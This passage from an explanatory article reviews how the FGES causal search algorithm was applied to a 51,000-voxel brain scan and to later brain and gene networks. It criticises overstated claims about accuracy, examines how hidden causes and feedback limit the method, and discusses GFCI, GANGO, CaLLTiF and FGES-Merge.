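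But in the 2017 simulations, when Ramsey and colleagues doubled the average degree from 2 to 4, recall fell by about seven percentage points at 1,000 variables and eight at 30,000. They did not test higher degrees, and the BOSS comparison tested them only on graphs of up to 1,000 variables. None of these tests covers the manual's case of a graph with many thousands of variables and an average degree of ten or more.

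## The brain scan and the claims for big data

Ramsey and colleagues also ran FGES on one real dataset, a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of a person at rest. An fMRI scanner images the brain every second or two and measures blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. The variables were about 51,000 voxels in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the observations were the successive images. Unlike in the simulations, nobody knew the correct graph.

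### The search over the cortex

Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues ran the search with penalty multipliers of 40, 20, 10 and 4 because cortical connections are dense. The run at 4 took 14 hours on a supercomputer, and lower penalties were not feasible.

| Penalty multiplier | Links found | Average links per voxel | Links with a direction | Links that reappear at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,013 | 0.2 | 97% | 93% |
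| 20 | 16,722 | 0.7 | 98% | 91% |
| 10 | 40,982 | 1.6 | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | 127,533 | 5.0 | 99.8% | |

How connected the cortex appears depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 40, the links involve at most 12,026 voxels, so at least three-quarters of the voxels in the cortex have none. With a penalty of 4, the average voxel has five links.

The way the score works makes high retention almost inevitable, so the retention figures in the last column are weak evidence of reliability. The score applies the same penalty, c ln n, to each new arrow, whichever variables it joins. Changing the multiplier c therefore changes where the search stops but not how it ranks the candidates. A run at 4 starts by adding nearly the same links in nearly the same order as a run at 40, and then adds more. The order can differ slightly because, under one-edge faithfulness, the penalty also determines which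 pairs count as uncorrelated. A link found at 40 is missing at 4 mainly when the backward phase has removed it because other links in the larger graph account for the association.

The figures therefore show that the search is stable within one dataset, but not that the links are real, since a false link with a strong correlation behind it would survive just as well. Glymour and colleagues make the general point in their review that stable output need not be causally correct.

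The score also treats the images as independent observations, but consecutive images resemble each other because blood oxygen peaks three to six seconds after neurons fire (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019, *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*). If three consecutive images carried only as much information as one independent image, a multiplier of 4 would protect against chance links no better than a multiplier of about 1.3 would with independent data.

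### Why the links may be wrong

Ramsey and colleagues say the brain analysis "only illustrates possibilities". Their first concern is that voxels can shift by millimeters between scans, even of the same person, so the same voxel label may refer to different tissue. They expect different scans to give quite different graphs.

In *Towards a Causome of the Brain*, Sanchez-Romero, Glymour and colleagues report estimating a separate graph of the cortex for each of 60 resting scans of one individual. The group therefore had the data to measure how much the graphs differ between scans, but the abstract gives no figure for how well they agreed. It also describes the links as undirected and the search for directions as work in progress, whereas the 2017 paper reports a direction for nearly every link.

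Pooling the scans would not solve the problem, because two variables can be independent in each of two datasets and still be associated in the combined data, for example if both have higher averages in one dataset. Ramsey and colleagues suggest scoring each possible link separately in every dataset and adding the link with the best total score to the graph. That avoids the false associations, but it still requires a voxel to represent the same thing in every scan. They hoped instead to use the links among voxels to build larger regions whose connections would be stable across scans. Most fMRI researchers already group voxels into regions before they look for connections, and Bielczyk and colleagues note that a single voxel is not a biologically meaningful part of the brain.

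Feedback is a more basic difficulty. *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* (Arab, Ghassami and colleagues, 2025) reports that nerve-tracing studies in primates have found two-way connections between brain areas to be much more common than one-way connections. A graph without loops can hold only one arrow between two variables, so even a perfect search for such a graph would miss one direction of every two-way connection.

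The brain also has unmeasured common causes. Suppose a structure L, outside the scanned area, drives two voxels X and Y that have no effect on each other. If each voxel's signal is the sum of L and its own noise, all with equal variance, the correlation between X and Y is 0.5. Adjusting for other voxels cannot fully remove this correlation unless they carry the same information as L. Adding a false link between X and Y therefore raises the score, and the increase grows with more data.

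The analysis covered only the cortex, so anything below it that drives two cortical voxels is a hidden cause. In *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, Rawls, Andrews and colleagues (2023) give the example of the small brain regions that supply serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine. They also point out that scanners and standard processing blur the image, which makes neighboring areas correlate for reasons unrelated to the brain. Causal searches will look for causes of those correlations too. Researchers usually reduce this problem by analyzing regions instead of voxels, but that option isn't available in a voxel-level search.

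Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge both feedback and hidden causes, and write that no method at the time could handle either in such large systems.

### Using FGES to look for hidden causes

Ogarrio, Spirtes and Ramsey, members of the same group, had already built a method for smaller systems that allows for hidden causes. *A Hybrid Causal Search Algorithm for Latent Variable Models* (2016) introduced the method, Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI), which uses FGES as its first stage.

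Glymour illustrates this with invented smoking data in which a hidden cause produces both smoking and cancer, parents' smoking affects only whether a person smokes, and a person's job affects only cancer.

1. GFCI runs FGES as if there were no hidden causes. With enough data, and without one-edge faithfulness, FGES might correctly link parents' smoking to smoking and job to cancer. It would also add two false links, one from smoking to cancer and one from parents' smoking to cancer.
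2. GFCI then tests whether linked variables are really independent, either outright or once other variables are known. Parents' smoking and cancer are independent, so it removes that link. Smoking and cancer stay dependent in every test, so their link remains.
3. It works out the directions again, now allowing for hidden causes. Since parents' smoking is not associated with cancer, nor job with smoking, GFCI draws a double-headed arrow between smoking and cancer, which means that neither causes the other and something unmeasured causes both.

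When the data leave one end of a link uncertain, as they often do, GFCI marks that end with a circle. A circle at X on an arrow into Y means that X may cause Y, a hidden variable may cause X and Y, or both.

The Center for Causal Discovery's *The Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) Algorithm for Continuous Variables* (2016) reports tests on simulated data with 1,000 variables and either 50 or 200 hidden ones. At least 97% of the links that GFCI reported were real. Its arrowheads were right at least 94% of the time, compared with 35% to 61% for three rival methods. But it found only 1% to 33% of the double-headed arrows that should have marked hidden causes, depending on the test, and did best with 2,000 observations and few hidden variables.

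GFCI still assumes no feedback, so it does not solve the problem for the brain. It also inherits the weaknesses of FGES on dense graphs, according to Tetrad's manual page *GFCI*. In *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) propose versions of GFCI that replace FGES in the first stage with newer searches, including BOSS.

### What the centers and Glymour claimed

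The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which ran the brain analysis, described it more confidently than the paper did. The center titled its article *CMU Group Uses PSC's Bridges to Nail Down Cause in Brain Region Activity*. Glymour told the center that he enjoyed finding that "we can do something that five years ago people said was impossible", which is a fair description of the scale of the search. He also called brain connectivity about the hardest statistical problem imaginable.

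Other statements in the article go beyond the evidence. According to PSC, FGES identified causal links in simulated brain areas with over 90% accuracy and their directions over 80% of the time. These figures match the precision in the million-variable test, but Ramsey and colleagues generated that graph at random rather than modeling it on a brain. The article also calls this the best performance of any statistical method tested to date, but it names no other method, and the 2017 paper does not compare FGES with any.

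In a 2016 abstract, *Fast, Accurate Causal Search Algorithms from the Center for Causal Discovery (CCD)*, Danks, Ramsey and colleagues reported more than 98% precision for a million variables in under 18 hours. The 2017 paper gives 93.9% in 11 hours. The results probably come from different runs, since those in the abstract fit Ramsey's 2015 search, which used a higher penalty. The abstract does not mention how much precision depends on the penalty.

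A second claim in the abstract is harder to defend. Danks and colleagues wrote that voxel-level fMRI data had been used to show that "enforcing sparsity does not reduce precision". Precision is the share of reported links that are real, so nobody can calculate it without knowing which links are real. If they meant retention figures like those in the 2017 paper, those figures do not measure precision.

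The abstract reports a search of 50,000 simulated variables in under 15 minutes on a four-core laptop. The brain scan had about as many variables but took 14 hours on 24 supercomputer nodes, mainly because so many voxels were correlated. PSC attributed the difficulty to the number of possible interactions, but that number was about the same in both cases.

Glymour's *Exploratory Research* (2019) argues more broadly that searching large datasets with suitable methods can be more reliable than confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses chosen in advance. He was answering critics such as John Ioannidis, who had argued that most published findings are false and that exploratory findings are especially doubtful. *The Evaluation of Discovery* (Ramsey, Zhang and Glymour, 2019) describes the search for formal methods of discovery as a central project of Western philosophy that philosophers gave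 up in the 20th century.

The argument depends on how rare true hypotheses are. In the million-variable simulation, only one pair in 500,000 had a direct link. Testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level would falsely link about 25 billion pairs by chance, while finding at most a million real links. FGES reported about 62,000 false links. When its assumptions hold, a search can be far more reliable than a series of separate tests.

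Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objected in *Glymour at the PSA* (2016) that Glymour was answering a different complaint from the one Ioannidis is, or ought to be, making, which is about findings that researchers get by cherry-picking. She notes that Glymour uses "confirmatory research" to mean going straight from a low p-value to a causal claim. Few defenders of confirmatory research would call that good practice. The brain analysis cannot settle the dispute, because its rate of false links is unknown.

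### Later studies of the brain

Researchers who adopted FGES for brain scans used it on far fewer variables and discarded the directions it gave to links. Rawls and colleagues describe a study of 442 resting-state datasets from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, with the cortex divided into 360 regions. FGES found the links between regions, and a separate rule, based on the skewed distribution of the signals, gave them directions. This combination, known as GANGO, allows feedback loops of three or more regions but not two-way links between a pair.

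Rawls and colleagues report that methods assuming Gaussian data usually still find the right links when the data are not Gaussian, but that in some known cases the directions they give those links become essentially random. That casts doubt on the arrows in the 51,000-voxel graph, so there was good reason to replace them.

They also list nine challenges for causal searches on fMRI data and rate GES, including its fast version, as meeting three: it works with any method of cleaning the data, handles many variables and needs few observations. It does not deal with feedback, hidden causes, blurring, slow sampling, dense connections or hubs. For dense networks they recommend newer searches such as BOSS. They call the GANGO results physiologically plausible, but the study had no correct graph to compare them with.

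Arab and colleagues considered only methods that can represent feedback, which ruled out FGES. They developed their own method, CaLLTiF, and tested it on simulated signals from a network of 91 macaque brain regions with 1,615 known connections, where it was more accurate than the four alternatives. They then applied it to 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, with 116 regions per brain. They had no known correct graph for these brains, so they treated strong agreement between people as an alternative form of validation.

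Agreement between results from different people's scans is better evidence than agreement between two runs on one scan, but a shared bias could also produce it. Most of CaLLTiF's links join signals from the same moment, and it marks these as two-way unless a delayed effect indicates a direction. This rule is a reasonable guess from anatomy, but it applies equally to every subject, so it could make their results agree.

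The two studies also disagree. Arab and colleagues found that influence at rest flows mainly from attention networks to sensory and motor areas, whereas they note that the GANGO study found a flow driven by the senses. Both used resting scans from the same project, so either at least one method gets the overall direction wrong or the answer depends on how researchers process the data. Stimulating or disrupting one region and measuring the effect on another would be a more direct test.

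### Genes and recent applications

The largest later application was a network of 20,708 human genes. Bernaola, Michiels and colleagues built it from measurements of gene activity in brain tissue and described it in *Learning massive interpretable gene regulatory networks of the human brain* (2023). FGES works best when every variable has few links, but some genes regulate very many others, so they divided the problem instead of running FGES on all the genes at once. Their method, FGES-Merge, selects likely neighbors for each gene, runs a modified FGES on each small group, and merges the results. It then removes the weakest links until the number left is realistic for a gene network.

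They tested FGES-Merge on three benchmark networks with reference answers: one simulated, one from the bacterium *E. coli* and one from yeast. It scored about as well as similar methods on the first two and was among the best on yeast. On the smallest network, with about 1,000 genes, it finished in just over an hour, while most of those methods had not finished after a day.

The human network had no such check. Some genes in it appeared to regulate more than a thousand others, which Bernaola and colleagues call unrealistic. They warn against reading the links as direct regulation, partly because two genes with the same regulator can easily end up falsely linked. They present the human network mainly as a demonstration of scale, much as Ramsey and colleagues had presented the brain scan.

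More recent uses have mostly been smaller. *LaGrACE* (2025) combined genes into groups with related activity, then ran FGES on the groups and some clinical variables. A 2025 study of autism, *Integrating causal discovery and clinically-relevant insights to explore directional relationships*, applied GFCI to a small set of variables and ruled out impossible effects in advance, such as IQ causing a person's sex. *Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis* (2026) ran FGES on emergency-department records and used medical knowledge to restrict the graph. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run FGES on thousands of real variables and then checked the links against a known answer or an experiment.

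Such a check is becoming possible, at least for genes. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* (2026) applies a different method to genome-scale experiments with thousands of interventions on genes, and compares the direct effects it finds with a database of protein interactions.
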